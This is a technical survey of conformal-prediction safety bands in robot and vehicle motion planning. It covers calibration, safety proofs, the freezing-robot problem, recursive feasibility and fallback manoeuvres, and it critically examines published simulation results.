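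Neither shape helps much when a person may do one of two very different things. For example, a pedestrian at a junction may be equally likely to wait at the kerb or to be four metres into the road after three seconds. The average forecast is then two metres into the road. If the pedestrian's position can vary by up to 40 centimetres around either outcome, a circle around the average needs a radius of 2.4 metres. It covers about 18 square metres, including the empty stretch in the middle. Two discs, one around each outcome, cover about one square metre in total.

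In *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (2023), Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues find such separate regions without needing several forecasts from the predictor. They look for clusters in the errors on one part of the calibration data and fit a simple shape around each. A position's score is the smallest of its normalised scores for these shapes, because it has to lie in only one of them. They then use a second part of the data to set the shapes' final size. They chose simple shapes because a planner can't easily handle more irregular regions in real time.

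Their test was a simulated junction where a car drives straight for half a second and then turns left, turns right or continues straight, with equal probability. The predictor assumes that the car will keep turning at its recent rate, so it always predicts that the car will go straight. For the position five seconds ahead, at 90 per cent coverage, three separate ellipses had 66.9 per cent less area than one circle, rectangles had 59.4 per cent less and close-fitting polygons had 68.9 per cent less. For a band over five time steps, the total area was 68.2 per cent smaller than with the weighted circles of Cleaveland and colleagues.

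Such a predictor makes a single circle look especially bad, because two out of three cars leave the forecast path completely. The fitted shapes also keep the same position relative to the forecast wherever the car is, so at a junction with no left turn, the band would still include a region for turning left unless the engineer calibrated that kind of junction separately.

### Coverage on recorded drives

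Cleaveland, Stamouli and their colleagues tested on simulated pedestrians. The same program produced both the calibration walks and the test walks, which made the test easier than one on recorded traffic.

On German motorways, calibration corrected bands that were much too narrow. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, forecast vehicles five seconds ahead in highD, a set of drone recordings from six sites. Their two predictors produced ellipses that were meant to contain 95 per cent of positions but contained only 62.0 and 67.5 per cent. Calibration on 685 scenes raised coverage to 95.4 and 95.7 per cent, and the average width grew from 1.57 to 2.11 metres for one predictor and from 2.24 to 2.61 metres for the other. These coverage figures are averages over time steps, so the share of vehicles that stayed inside for the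 full five seconds cannot be higher and may be much lower. With 685 scenes, a δ/T split over 20 steps would have to use the largest recorded score at each step.

Huang, He and Miao got much worse results for city driving in *CUQDS*, using recordings from Miami and Pittsburgh and a target coverage of 90 per cent. Their method estimates a spread for each forecast and multiplies it by a factor that they adjust as new results arrive. Across four predictors, coverage was 71.6 to 83.2 per cent with the adjustment and 49.7 to 60.3 per cent without it. For one of the predictors, LaneGCN, ordinary split conformal prediction with a fixed factor gave coverage of 40.2 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent with the adjusted factor.

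Huang, He and Miao attribute the difference to a shift between the calibration and test data. That may be part of it, but the fixed factor did even worse than the 49.7 per cent they measured for LaneGCN with no calibration. Such a large shortfall within the same two cities could also come from how they set up or measured the intervals. Even their best result was almost seven points below the target.

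*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports whole-path coverage on nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,300 hours of driving. It uses CopulaCPTS to calibrate eight-second forecasts separately for four kinds of situation. The areas in the table are averages over time steps and over the alternative paths the predictor outputs.

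| Situation | Coverage, 90% target | Area (m²) | Coverage, 95% target | Area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 | 99.0% | 529 |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 92.8% | 118 | 96.5% | 390 |
| Lane changes | 88.3% | 233 | 93.7% | 657 |
| Junctions | 91.6% | 691 | 95.8% | 1,313 |

Coverage was close to the target or above it, with lane changes slightly below, but the regions were large. At junctions, the region measured 1,313 square metres, the area of a square 36 metres on each side. Shu and colleagues also count a hit if the vehicle stays within the band around any one of the predicted paths. A planner that relies on this coverage has to avoid the bands around all of them, so the blocked area can be even larger. By the researchers' own measure of reliability, junction forecasts were usable for only the first 1.1 of the eight seconds, even with a coverage target of 80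 per cent.

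## How a planner uses the band, and the safety argument

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian, and the band around the pedestrian's forecast position has a radius of 0.3 metres one step ahead and 1.2 metres four steps ahead. The planned route must then stay at least 0.8 metres from the forecast position at the first step and 1.7 metres at the fourth. Engineers call this constraint tightening, because the larger distances leave the planner fewer positions to choose from.

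If d is the distance the robot must keep from the person and C(k) is the radius of the band k steps ahead, the requirement in the MPC problem becomes

|x(k) − Ŷ(k)| ≥ d + C(k), for k = 1, …, H.

Lindemann and colleagues state it more generally, so that it covers requirements other than distance. Let c(x, y) be a number that is zero or positive whenever the robot at x and the agent at y meet the requirement. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that c can change for each metre the agent moves: |c(x, y′) − c(x, y″)| ≤ L|y′ − y″|. A forecast that is wrong by up to C(k) metres can make c wrong by up to L × C(k), so the planner demands

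c(x(k), Ŷ(k)) ≥ L × C(k).

For collision avoidance, c is |x − y| − d and L is 1, which gives the distances above. For a robot that has to stay within five metres of someone it is filming, c is 5 − |x − y| and L is again 1. Where the band's radius is 1.2 metres, the robot must plan to stay within 3.8 metres of the person's forecast position.

### The algorithm

A robot that replans makes new forecasts at every step, so each forecast needs two times. Let Ŷ(s|t) be the position at step s as forecast at step t, and C(s|t) the radius of the band around it. The algorithm of Lindemann and colleagues has 14 lines, and the first nine run before the robot moves:

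- Line 1 divides the failure probability by the number of steps in the run, giving δ/T.
- Line 2 computes the rank p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ/T)⌉.
- Lines 3 and 4 go through every step t of the run and, for each, the H steps s that follow it.
- Lines 5 and 6 run the predictor on each calibration trajectory, using only what was observable at step t, and compute the error |Y(s) − Ŷ(s|t)|.
- Lines 7 to 9 add an infinite error to the list, in case there are too few recordings, then sort the list and store the p-th smallest error as C(s|t).
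- Line 10 starts the run itself. At each step, the robot observes its own position and everyone else's (line 11), forecasts the next H steps (line 12), solves the MPC problem with the tightened constraints (line 13) and carries out the first command (line 14).

The bands add almost no computing time while the robot is moving, because their radii are already in a table. Most of the time goes into solving the optimization problem in line 13. Lindemann and colleagues point out that this problem is easier if it is convex, but collision avoidance is not convex, since two positions on opposite sides of a pedestrian can both be allowed when the point halfway between them is not. In their simulations they used Ipopt, a solver for general nonlinear problems. Such a solver may return a route that is better than similar routes but not the best overall, or fail to find a route when one exists.

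### The argument and its two proofs

The case for safety rests on four premises:

1. The agents behave as in the calibration data. Their trajectories and the recorded ones are independent draws from the same distribution, or at least exchangeable.
2. The robot's actions do not change how the agents behave.
3. The robot knows where the agents are now, and it knows its own dynamics, so each command takes it exactly where the plan predicts.
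4. At every step, a plan exists that meets the tightened constraints, and the solver finds it.

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot keeps the distance d from every agent at every step of the run.

Lindemann and colleagues prove this first for a robot that makes one plan at the start, with H = T, and follows it to the end. Engineers call this open-loop control. The plan satisfies |x(s) − Ŷ(s|0)| ≥ d + C(s|0) at every step s. Each band misses with probability at most δ/T, so by Boole's inequality all T of them contain the agent with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the triangle inequality gives

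|x(s) − Y(s)| ≥ |x(s) − Ŷ(s|0)| − |Y(s) − Ŷ(s|0)| ≥ d + C(s|0) − C(s|0) = d.

The proof assumes that the robot's actual position matches its planned position x(s), so the dynamics must be known. It also applies the calibrated radii to people who are now sharing the space with the robot, so it requires that they not react to the robot. The argument does not cover people the sensors miss.

Under closed-loop control, the robot replans as it moves, so it never reaches most of the positions it plans. At step t it carries out one command, which takes it to a position x(t + 1) that must satisfy |x(t + 1) − Ŷ(t + 1|t)| ≥ d + C(t + 1|t). By the same subtraction, the robot is at least d from the agent at step t + 1 if the agent is inside the band for that step. A run contains T of these one-step bands, with radii C(1|0), C(2|1), …, C(T|T − 1). Each band fails to contain the agent with probability at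 most δ/T, so they all contain the agent with probability at least 1 − δ.

The closed-loop proof does not use the bands for two or more steps ahead. If an engineer set them all to zero, the conclusion would still follow from the premises, but the fourth premise would often be false. With half-second steps, the one-step band restricts only where the car may be half a second from now. A car moving at 13.8 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 1.7 seconds to stop, so it could get into a position from which no plan clears the next band. The bands for later steps make the car slow down earlier, while it still has a choice of routes.

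A designer can therefore give distant steps lower coverage without weakening the closed-loop guarantee, provided that plans continue to exist. One of the planners in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* does something similar. It lowers the required confidence linearly from the start of the horizon to the end, and the robot carries out only the first segment of each route before replanning.

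Both proofs cover the time steps but not the moments between them. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) covers those moments for a simulated quadrotor by adding a margin equal to the combined distance that the quadrotor and an obstacle can travel in half a step at top speed. Half a step is enough because no moment is further than that from the nearest check. At 62 steps per second, the margin is 3.8 centimetres. For a car at 13.8 metres per second, a pedestrian at 2 metres per second and half-second steps, the same formula gives almost four metres.

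### Leaving the band without a collision

The proofs treat every miss as a failure, but most misses do no harm. Suppose the robot passes 0.8 metres from the forecast, the closest allowed, and the pedestrian turns out to be 0.4 metres from the forecast instead of the permitted 0.3. The two are 1.2 metres apart if the error is directly away from the robot, and 0.89 metres apart if it is sideways. The distance falls below 0.5 metres only if the error points within about 31 degrees of the direction to the robot, which covers about a sixth of all directions. Even then, the two need not touch if the 0.5 metres includes a margin.

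This example is unfavourable to the robot, since it places the robot right at the edge of the allowed area. Planners tend to put it there because the route that best meets their objective often runs along a constraint. When the pedestrian is on the other side of the street, a miss of this size makes no difference.

Replanning makes many other misses irrelevant. Hu separates misses anywhere in a plan from misses during the part that the quadrotor flies before a new plan replaces it:

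P(collision) ≤ P(miss in the part flown) ≤ P(miss anywhere in the plan).

In simulations with obstacles that did not give way, on average the relevant part of a plan lasted 89 steps, but the quadrotor flew only 1.7 of them before replanning. An obstacle left its predicted region at some point in 17.02 per cent of plans. The rate for the part flown was 0.093 per cent, and there were no collisions.

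So δ is an upper limit on the probability that the robot comes closer than the required distance, and the actual rate may be far lower. This limit depends on all four premises, so it no longer holds if no plan exists or if a pedestrian reacts to the robot in a way the recordings do not contain.

### The two original simulations

Lindemann and colleagues first tested the method on pedestrians generated by ORCA, a program in which simulated walkers steer around one another. They collected 4,500 scenes with three pedestrians and used 2,000 to train the predictor, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. Each run had 20 steps of an eighth of a second, and δ was 0.05, so each radius was the 1,996th smallest of the 2,000 calibration errors.

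In 498 of the 500 test scenes, the bands drawn at the start contained the pedestrians at all 20 steps. This is 99.6 per cent against a target of 95, and dividing δ by T probably accounts for much of the excess. The planner minimised the sum of squared speeds, a stand-in for distance travelled, and replanning lowered the average from 414 to 367.1. The researchers set the required distance d to zero for illustration and did not report how many of the 500 runs violated it, so this simulation tests the bands more than the planner.

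The second simulation, with the car at the junction, used CARLA, a driving simulator. The four pedestrians walked between random points at random speeds. There were 1,000 recordings for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each drive lasted 30 seconds, or 60 planning steps, which was too long to plan in full at the start.

To make the planner work, the researchers departed from their algorithm in three ways:

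- They divided δ by 30 instead of 60, because recording in CARLA is slow and they had limited data. The 1,500 recordings exceeded the minimum of 1,199 for 60 steps, but each radius would then have been the largest error in the file. With 30 it was the second largest. Over 60 steps, Boole's inequality then guarantees only 90 per cent.
- The radius for a given number of steps ahead varied little over the drive, so they used the smallest value throughout. At other moments the band was slightly too small.
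- They let the planner break a distance constraint at a cost, using what engineers call slack variables. The planner's simple model of the car did not match the car in CARLA, and without slack it could have been left with no plan.

The car came closer than the required distance in one of the 100 test drives. Lindemann and colleagues take this to confirm their theorem, but after these changes the theorem no longer applies to the drive they simulated. The result is still encouraging, because if the true rate were 5 per cent, one violation or none in 100 drives would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. The one-step bands held in 99.985 per cent of checks, and the theory required 99.83. The pedestrians followed recorded paths, so the drives did not test what happens when people react to the car.

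### When the robot's own motion is uncertain

The planner in CARLA needed slack variables because the car did not go exactly where the plan predicted, so the third premise was false. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, calibrate this kind of error too. They plan routes with an approximate model of the robot, run them on the true system and record the largest gap between the planned and actual paths for each route. Ranking these gaps gives a radius q. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by q and shrinks the goal area by the same amount, and the proof again uses the triangle inequality.

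They tested this on a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances and a learned model of its motion, using 100 calibration problems. With a 90 per cent target, every route the planner returned reached the goal without a collision. On the same problems, routes planned without the extra margin succeeded about 55 per cent of the time. These figures exclude problems where the planner found no route with the margin. Such problems became more common as the target rose.

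The obstacles in this test did not move. For a robot among pedestrians, an engineer could in principle require a distance of d + C(k) + q. Allowing a 5 per cent chance of error for the pedestrians and another 5 per cent for the robot would then give an overall guarantee of 90 per cent.

### Other planners that use bands

Tightened distances take effect only when the robot's planned path reaches the edge of a band. A control barrier function makes the robot respond earlier. For a round obstacle, the planner in *Safe-Ballbot* uses

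D(k) = (distance to the forecast ÷ enlarged radius)² − 1,

where the enlarged radius includes the obstacle, the robot and the band. D is positive outside the enlarged obstacle. The planner requires D(k + 1) ≥ 0.8 × D(k), so D can shrink by at most a fifth per step and never reaches zero if it starts above it. The robot can therefore come close to an obstacle only gradually.

The test had 30 simulated scenarios with two obstacles that turned and changed speed at random. A planner that assumed steady motion hit an obstacle in seven of them. With bands calibrated to 90 per cent at each step, it hit none. The bands grew from 1.7 to 61 centimetres over 2.5 seconds. The planner made larger detours with them than a planner that knew the obstacles' future paths, with a median closest approach of 28 centimetres compared with 13. In a single 90-second run among three obstacles, the bands reduced collisions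 from three to one; a guarantee for each step does not rule out a collision.

Other planners search a network of places instead of optimising a smooth path. The global planner in *Time-aware Motion Planning* builds on safe-interval path planning, which stores the periods when each place is free. This needs far less memory than a separate entry for every moment. The global planner stores these periods for several confidence levels. It estimates the confidence that a place is safe as the share of calibration errors smaller than the distance between that place and the nearest forecast position.

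Boole's inequality then limits the risk of a whole route to the sum of the risks at its points. With twenty points, the limit is 20 per cent at 99 per cent confidence and 100 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the coverage holds at each chosen level, although the search picks the levels after seeing the forecasts. If the search tends to accept low confidence in scenes where the predictor is also unusually bad, the sum understates the risk. The published simulations are illustrations and do not measure how often this happens.

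A robot may also be unsure of its own position. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, consider a robot that knows only which block of four grid cells it is in. They model its task as a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), in which the robot must act on incomplete information about its state. The planner simulates thousands of possible futures before each move, and a "shield" removes unsafe actions. The shield marks the cells too close to a forecast position at each of the next three steps, using bands that adapt as new errors arrive. It then works backwards from the third step and removes any action that could lead to a marked cell or to a position with no safe move left.

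The test used recorded pedestrian movements and a 95 per cent target. In the busiest scene, with 200 pedestrians, the robot without a shield kept its distance 89.5 per cent of the time and took 39.6 seconds for the average trip. With a shield that ignored forecast errors, the figures rose to 93.1 per cent and 65.7 seconds, and with the bands they rose to 95.1 per cent and 74.3 seconds. Most of the delay therefore came from the shield itself.

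The target here is an average over time, which is much weaker than Lindemann and colleagues' guarantee for a whole run. On a 74-second trip, it allows the robot to be too close for nearly four seconds. In the busiest scene, the closest approach with the bands averaged 0.25 grid cells when the required distance was 0.5, so a typical trip broke the requirement at least once. The method also assumes that the robot always knows the pedestrians' exact positions, even though it does not know its own.

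Bands can also be added to a controller that has already learned to navigate by trial and error. In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) train a second neural network as a filter. It takes the forecasts, the radii and the controller's intended path, and outputs commands that keep the robot as close as possible to that path while staying outside the bands. In 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, the filter reduced collisions from 49 to 10 and raised the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds.

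The formal guarantee is weaker than those numbers might suggest. Training only penalizes the network for entering a band, and nothing stops the finished network from entering one, so Strawn and colleagues state the guarantee on the condition that the filter meets its constraints. They also collected only 1,000 calibration trajectories, but with δ = 0.01 and runs of 80 steps, their algorithm needs at least 7,999 for a finite radius. The radii they used were finite, so they presumably came from a less strict setting.

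Hu's filter checks each of the quadrotor's commands in flight. It simulates the learned controller's next move followed by a backup manoeuvre, and accepts the move only if the quadrotor would reach a safe place without entering any obstacle's predicted region. Otherwise, it searches for another safe manoeuvre or continues with the last plan that passed. The size of each region depends on an assumed limit on the obstacle's acceleration, which the filter adjusts during the flight according to recent errors.

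Among obstacles that did not give way, the controller without a filter completed 76.22 per cent of its tasks and had 137 collisions. With the limit fixed at a worst case of 1 metre per second squared, the filter prevented every collision, but the quadrotor completed only 0.69 per cent of its tasks. The adjusted limit raised the completion rate to 75.69 per cent, still without a collision. This setting assumes that a refuge outside the traffic is always available. Hu does not treat the absence of collisions as guaranteed, because some obstacles accelerated harder than the highest limit the filter could set.

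## When no route clears the bands

The planners above keep their distance only if, at every step, at least one plan is feasible, meaning it meets all the tightened constraints. When no plan is feasible, the optimisation problem has no solution, and the safety proof does not cover what the robot does next.

This can happen in an ordinary corridor. Suppose the corridor is three metres wide and a person is walking down the middle towards the robot. The robot has a radius of 25 centimetres, so its centre can be at most 1.25 metres from the middle. As in the earlier example, it must stay 0.5 metres from the person, and the band's radius grows from 0.3 metres one step ahead to 1.2 metres four steps ahead. If the radius grows evenly, the route must clear the forecast position by 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7 metres at the four steps. The last two distances are more than the 1.25 metres available. The planner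 therefore finds no way past the person until the two are about to meet, when the robot may not have time to reach the wall. Waiting does not help, because the person keeps coming and the blocked stretch soon covers the robot's own position. Yet if the robot kept to the wall and the person kept to the middle, they would pass 1.25 metres apart, two and a half times the required distance.

### The freezing robot problem

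*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this failure the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

Because growing uncertainty widens the bands, some researchers tried to limit it. Noel Du Toit and Joel Burdick held it at the level of the measurement noise, reasoning that the robot would replan before the distant forecasts mattered. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, accepts that small uncertainties are enough when the crowd is sparse, but argues that uncertainty is not the underlying cause, because a dense crowd can block a robot that forecasts every path perfectly. Three people walking abreast, 90 centimetres apart, would close the corridor above even if the bands had no width, since the middle of each gap is only 45 centimetres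 from the people on either side. During one run in a university cafeteria, a robot that did not expect people to make room for it took such a wide detour that it hit a wall.

So better calibration cannot stop a planner from freezing in a dense crowd if it ignores people's willingness to step aside. In less crowded places, such as the corridor with one person, whether there is a way through still depends on the width of the band.

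In *Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments*, Shin, Lee and Yang (2025) counted how often planners had no feasible plan. Their simulated robot moved through five recorded pedestrian scenes, planning 12 steps (4.8 seconds) ahead. One planner, from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023), uses bands that widen after a miss and narrow after a hit. With a coverage target of 90 per cent, it had no feasible plan at 32 to 67 per cent of the steps, depending on the scene. Standing still was one of the robot's nine possible commands, so at those steps even staying put would not have cleared the bands.

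### Stopping is not always safe

A small robot on a pavement can usually stop without much harm, but a car in traffic may not be able to. Suppose two cars are travelling at 13.8 metres per second, one behind the other, and the front car brakes hard because its planner has found no route. If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars will collide unless they were at least 13.8 metres apart. A car that stops halfway across a junction also blocks vehicles that have a green light.

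Even at walking pace, stopping can lead to a collision. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) observed that pedestrians sometimes ran into a simulated robot that had stopped because its bands left no feasible route. Shin and colleagues suspect that stopping also caused some of the collisions in their tests. The pedestrians in both studies followed recorded paths and could not step around the robot, as most real people would. The collisions are therefore weak evidence of how often people would walk into a stationary robot, but they show that a planner cannot assume that stopping is always safe.

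### Keeping the old bands

A planner has recursive feasibility if having a feasible plan at the start ensures that it will have one at every later step. The basic method lacks this property. The planner may find a route to the goal at the start, but one step later it makes new forecasts and draws new bands, and the rest of that route may run through one of them.

Stamouli and colleagues solve the problem for a robot with a fixed number of steps, T, that plans to the end of its run each time. Engineers call this a shrinking horizon, since there is one step fewer to plan each time. At step t, the planner already has several bands for each future step s, issued at steps 0, 1, …, t. The robot only has to clear the least restrictive of them:

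max over r = 0, …, t of [ |x(s) − Ŷ(s|r)| − d − C(s|r) ] ≥ 0.

The area closed to the robot is then the overlap of all these bands, each enlarged by d. A new band can only shrink this overlap or leave it unchanged, so any position that was allowed when the robot made its last plan is still allowed, and the rest of that plan remains feasible. The same reasoning applies at every later step, provided the robot always ends up exactly where it planned to be.

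The robot can choose any of the bands for a given step without losing the guarantee, because the single score described earlier covers every forecast made during the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, every band (210 of them when T = 20) contains the person at the time it covers. When all of them do, clearing any one band for a step is enough to keep the distance d, by the same triangle inequality as before. The method of Lindemann and colleagues could not reuse earlier bands in this way, because its δ/T split covers only the 20 one-step bands. Splitting δ = 0.1 among all 210 would require at least 2,099 calibration trajectories, and Stamouli and colleagues had 610.

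The rule stops constraining the robot when a forecast fails badly enough. Suppose a person turns round, and the new band lies so far from the old one that the two do not overlap, even after the planner enlarges them by d. At least one of the bands must have missed, so this run belongs to the share δ in which the guarantee allows a failure. Every position now clears at least one of the two bands, so the constraint no longer keeps the robot out of any area, including the place where the latest forecast puts the person. Software could detect that the bands have separated and start an emergency manoeuvre, but the published algorithm contains no such check.

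The researchers tested feasibility in a single simulated run, since the coverage test described earlier did not measure it. A robot had 2.5 seconds to reach a target about 6.6 metres away among three pedestrians, and at the final step it had to be within five centimetres of the target in each direction. The planner of Lindemann and colleagues rated the target as safe at the start, but two steps later one pedestrian's new band covered it, and no feasible plan remained. The new planner found a route throughout. This run illustrates the theorem but does not show how often the older planner gets stuck. The strict deadline also put the older planner at a disadvantage, since a robot that could arrive a few seconds late might have waited for the pedestrian to pass.

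The theorem assumes that a feasible plan exists at the start, which may be the hardest condition to meet on a busy street. It also assumes that the run has a known end. A ten-minute delivery with half-second steps has 1,200 steps and 720,600 forecast positions per person, and one score would have to cover them all. A robot that looks only H steps ahead adds a new step to the end of its plan each time it replans, and no earlier plan guarantees that this step can be feasible.

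### Soft constraints and fallback manoeuvres

Another remedy is the slack that Lindemann and colleagues allowed in their driving simulation. The planner may fall short of the distance requirement by an amount z(k) at step k, which adds a penalty to the cost of the plan:

|x(k) − Ŷ(k)| ≥ d + C(k) − z(k), with z(k) ≥ 0 and an added cost of w × (z(1) + … + z(H)).

This is a soft constraint. Crowded bands can no longer make the problem unsolvable, because a large enough z(k) makes any distance acceptable. The weight w is hard to choose. If it is small, the robot cuts through bands to save time, and if it is very large, the robot behaves much as it would under the original constraint. The safety proof does not apply to any step where z(k) is above zero.

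Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, use soft constraints to propose a route and then check it against the bands. They call the procedure "relax-then-verify". At each step, it works as follows:

- The planner finds a route for the next 12 steps, with a penalty for coming too close to people.
- A separate program checks whether the whole route clears every band by the required distance. If so, the robot carries out the first command.
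- If not, the program checks a small library of fallback manoeuvres, such as holding still, slowing down, or braking while going straight or turning. It chooses among those that clear the bands, favouring a wide margin, low speed and smooth motion.
- If none of them passes, the robot brakes within its acceleration limits, and the software checks this manoeuvre too. If braking also fails, the software records the step as uncertified.

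The guarantee takes these failures into account. Over a run of T steps,

share of steps too close to someone ≤ δ + r(T) + share with a missing pedestrian track + share uncertified.

Here r(T) is an allowance for the time the bands take to adapt, and it goes to zero as the run gets longer. The formula effectively counts every uncertified step as a violation. That is sounder than assuming that braking is safe, but it doesn't limit the number of uncertified steps. If δ is 10 per cent and the robot spends another 15 per cent of its steps without a certified move, it could be too close a quarter of the time without contradicting the theorem. Guo and colleagues do not report the uncertified share in their tests. The allowance r(T) also shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/log T, so halving its value at 1,000 steps would take a run of about a million steps.

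The method was tested in a simulated area of 10 by 10 metres, with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians who walked towards the robot, across its path or in random directions. Each planner had ten trials in each of the nine combinations of crowd size and walking direction. CoCoNav reached the goal in 83 of its 90 trials and had a collision in two.

The adaptive planner of Dixit and colleagues rarely hit anyone but often failed to reach its goal. With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, it took 102.49 seconds on average, compared with 39.43 for CoCoNav. Most of its trials timed out, and none succeeded. A planner without bands, which replanned from current observations, collided in every trial in the same setting.

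The differences in travel time are too large to be due to chance, but ten trials give only a rough estimate of the collision rate. A planner that collides in a quarter of its trials has about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten trials without a collision. With eight pedestrians walking in random directions, CoCoNav's collision rate is 10 per cent in the main comparison, but the full method's rate is 20 per cent in a later comparison of calibration methods, in what looks like the same setting. If the later comparison also used ten trials, the difference is a single collision.

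Another test with eight pedestrians measured the effect of the checking step. With soft constraints alone, the robot took 26.75 seconds and came within 0.52 metres of the nearest person on average. With the check, the figures were 28.83 seconds and 0.56 metres. A version with penalties so high that they acted almost like the original constraints took 46.82 seconds and stayed 0.65 metres away. The check therefore added about two seconds and four centimetres of distance, but the closest approach varied from trial to trial by about the same distance.

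Guo and colleagues also installed the system on a four-legged robot with lidar and a camera. They describe the hardware and how fast the software ran, but not the number of trials, arrivals or collisions. In the abstract, they cite these experiments as evidence of a good balance between safety and speed, but they give supporting numbers only for the simulations.

### Calibrating the decision instead of the forecast

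Bands can block a robot because of errors that have nothing to do with its route, such as a bad forecast for someone on the far side of a square. Lekeufack and colleagues propose calibrating the robot's decisions directly instead of using bands.

Their method has one control variable, λ, that sets how boldly the robot behaves. After each step, the software measures a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot came too close to someone and 0 if it did not. It then compares the loss with a target ε and adjusts λ:

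λ(t + 1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t)),

where η is the size of the adjustment. A loss above the target makes the robot more cautious, and a loss below it makes the robot bolder. A forecast error that doesn't affect the loss has no effect on λ.

The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. After t steps, the average loss is exactly

ε + (λ(1) − λ(t + 1))/(ηt).

It can exceed ε by much only if λ has fallen a long way. Lekeufack and colleagues rule this out by assuming that there is a safe setting, λ_safe. If λ stays at or below it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps must be no higher than ε, whatever the people do. Then λ cannot fall below λ_safe − Kη, and

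average loss ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If ε = 0.05, K = 5 and (λ(1) − λ_safe)/η = 10, the limit is 20 per cent after 100 steps and 6.5 per cent after 1,000. The limit holds even when the data are not exchangeable and the robot cannot clear the band.

However, assuming that a safe setting exists brings back much of the original problem. If people can walk into a stationary robot, or a car cannot stop in time, no setting is safe regardless of what people do. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe setting may not exist, and that showing one does requires knowledge of the particular application. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) relies on the same condition for groups of robots.

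The method also no longer gives a probability that a whole run will be free of violations. It limits the average of a chosen loss over time. In their navigation test, Lekeufack and colleagues based the loss on the distance to the nearest person and aimed for an average distance of at least two metres. The robot crossed one recorded scene from a university campus, always with the same start and goal. With adaptive bands, it took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at all three adjustment speeds they tried. With the new method, it took 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three highest adjustment speeds, but at the lowest it took 20 seconds and collided. In that run, its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the target. A planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres and also collided, so meeting the target was not evidence of safety in this scene.

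A second version of the method sets λ before deployment, using n recorded cases. It picks the least cautious setting whose average loss on them is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. With 99 cases, ε = 0.05 and a loss of 1 for each collision, that allows four collisions. The expected loss in the next case is then at most ε, if the cases are exchangeable. The designer needs a simulator to find what would have happened in each case at every setting of λ. The proof also assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss, which is false if stopping makes the robot more likely to be hit.

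### Counting only the errors that matter

Shin and colleagues keep the distance constraint but change the nonconformity score. For a position x that the robot might occupy, the score is

max(0, distance from x to the nearest forecast position − distance from x to the nearest true position).

The score measures how much closer someone came to x than the forecast implied. If a person was forecast to walk towards x but walked away, the ordinary error might be two metres, but this score is zero. By the triangle inequality, the score never exceeds the largest ordinary error in the scene, so with the same data and the same target, the new constraint leaves the robot at least as much room as the old one.

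The score depends on x, so each possible route needs its own calibration, which weakens the guarantee. The robot chooses among nine commands at each step, so the proof adds up nine failure probabilities. With δ = 0.1, it guarantees a safe distance only 1 − 9 × 0.1, or 10 per cent, of the time in the long run. Shin and colleagues point out that the nine failures tend to happen together, so the real figure is much higher. The proof also assumes that a feasible plan exists at every step.

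That assumption was false in all five of their scenes. The table compares their planner with the adaptive bands of Dixit and colleagues and with the method of Lekeufack and colleagues, which penalizes closeness and so always returns a plan.

| Scene | No feasible plan: adaptive bands | No feasible plan: new score | Too close: adaptive bands | Too close: new score | Too close: calibrated decisions |
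|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zara1 | 49.1% | 18.5% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| zara2 | 67.2% | 37.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| univ | 34.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| hotel | 50.5% | 46.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| eth | 32.0% | 73.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The percentages are shares of time steps, from three runs per scene and one longer run in "univ", the most crowded scene. The new score left the robot without a plan less often in three scenes and more often in two. In "univ", the extra room let the robot drive into the middle of the crowd, where people closed in from all sides and trapped it for a time. Of the three methods, only the new score got the robot to the goal there, after about 105 seconds. With adaptive bands, the robot wandered along the edge of the scene without coming too close to anyone, but it never reached the goal. In "eth", the recordings pick up many pedestrians only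 near the centre, so people suddenly appeared close to the robot and the new score jumped.

Calibrated decisions kept the robot at a safe distance most often in four of the five scenes, but also made it slow. In the four smaller scenes, its average trip took 91 to 99 of the 100 steps allowed, and in "univ" it moved back and forth near the goal until time ran out.

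## Average coverage and rare danger

Even if a planner always finds a route, its safety depends on bands whose coverage is only an average. Suppose a company tests its band on 1,000 crossings. In 950 of them, people walk across as usual and stay inside the band. In the other 50, someone runs into the road and goes outside the band. Coverage meets the 95 per cent target, even though the band failed in all 50 of the most dangerous crossings.

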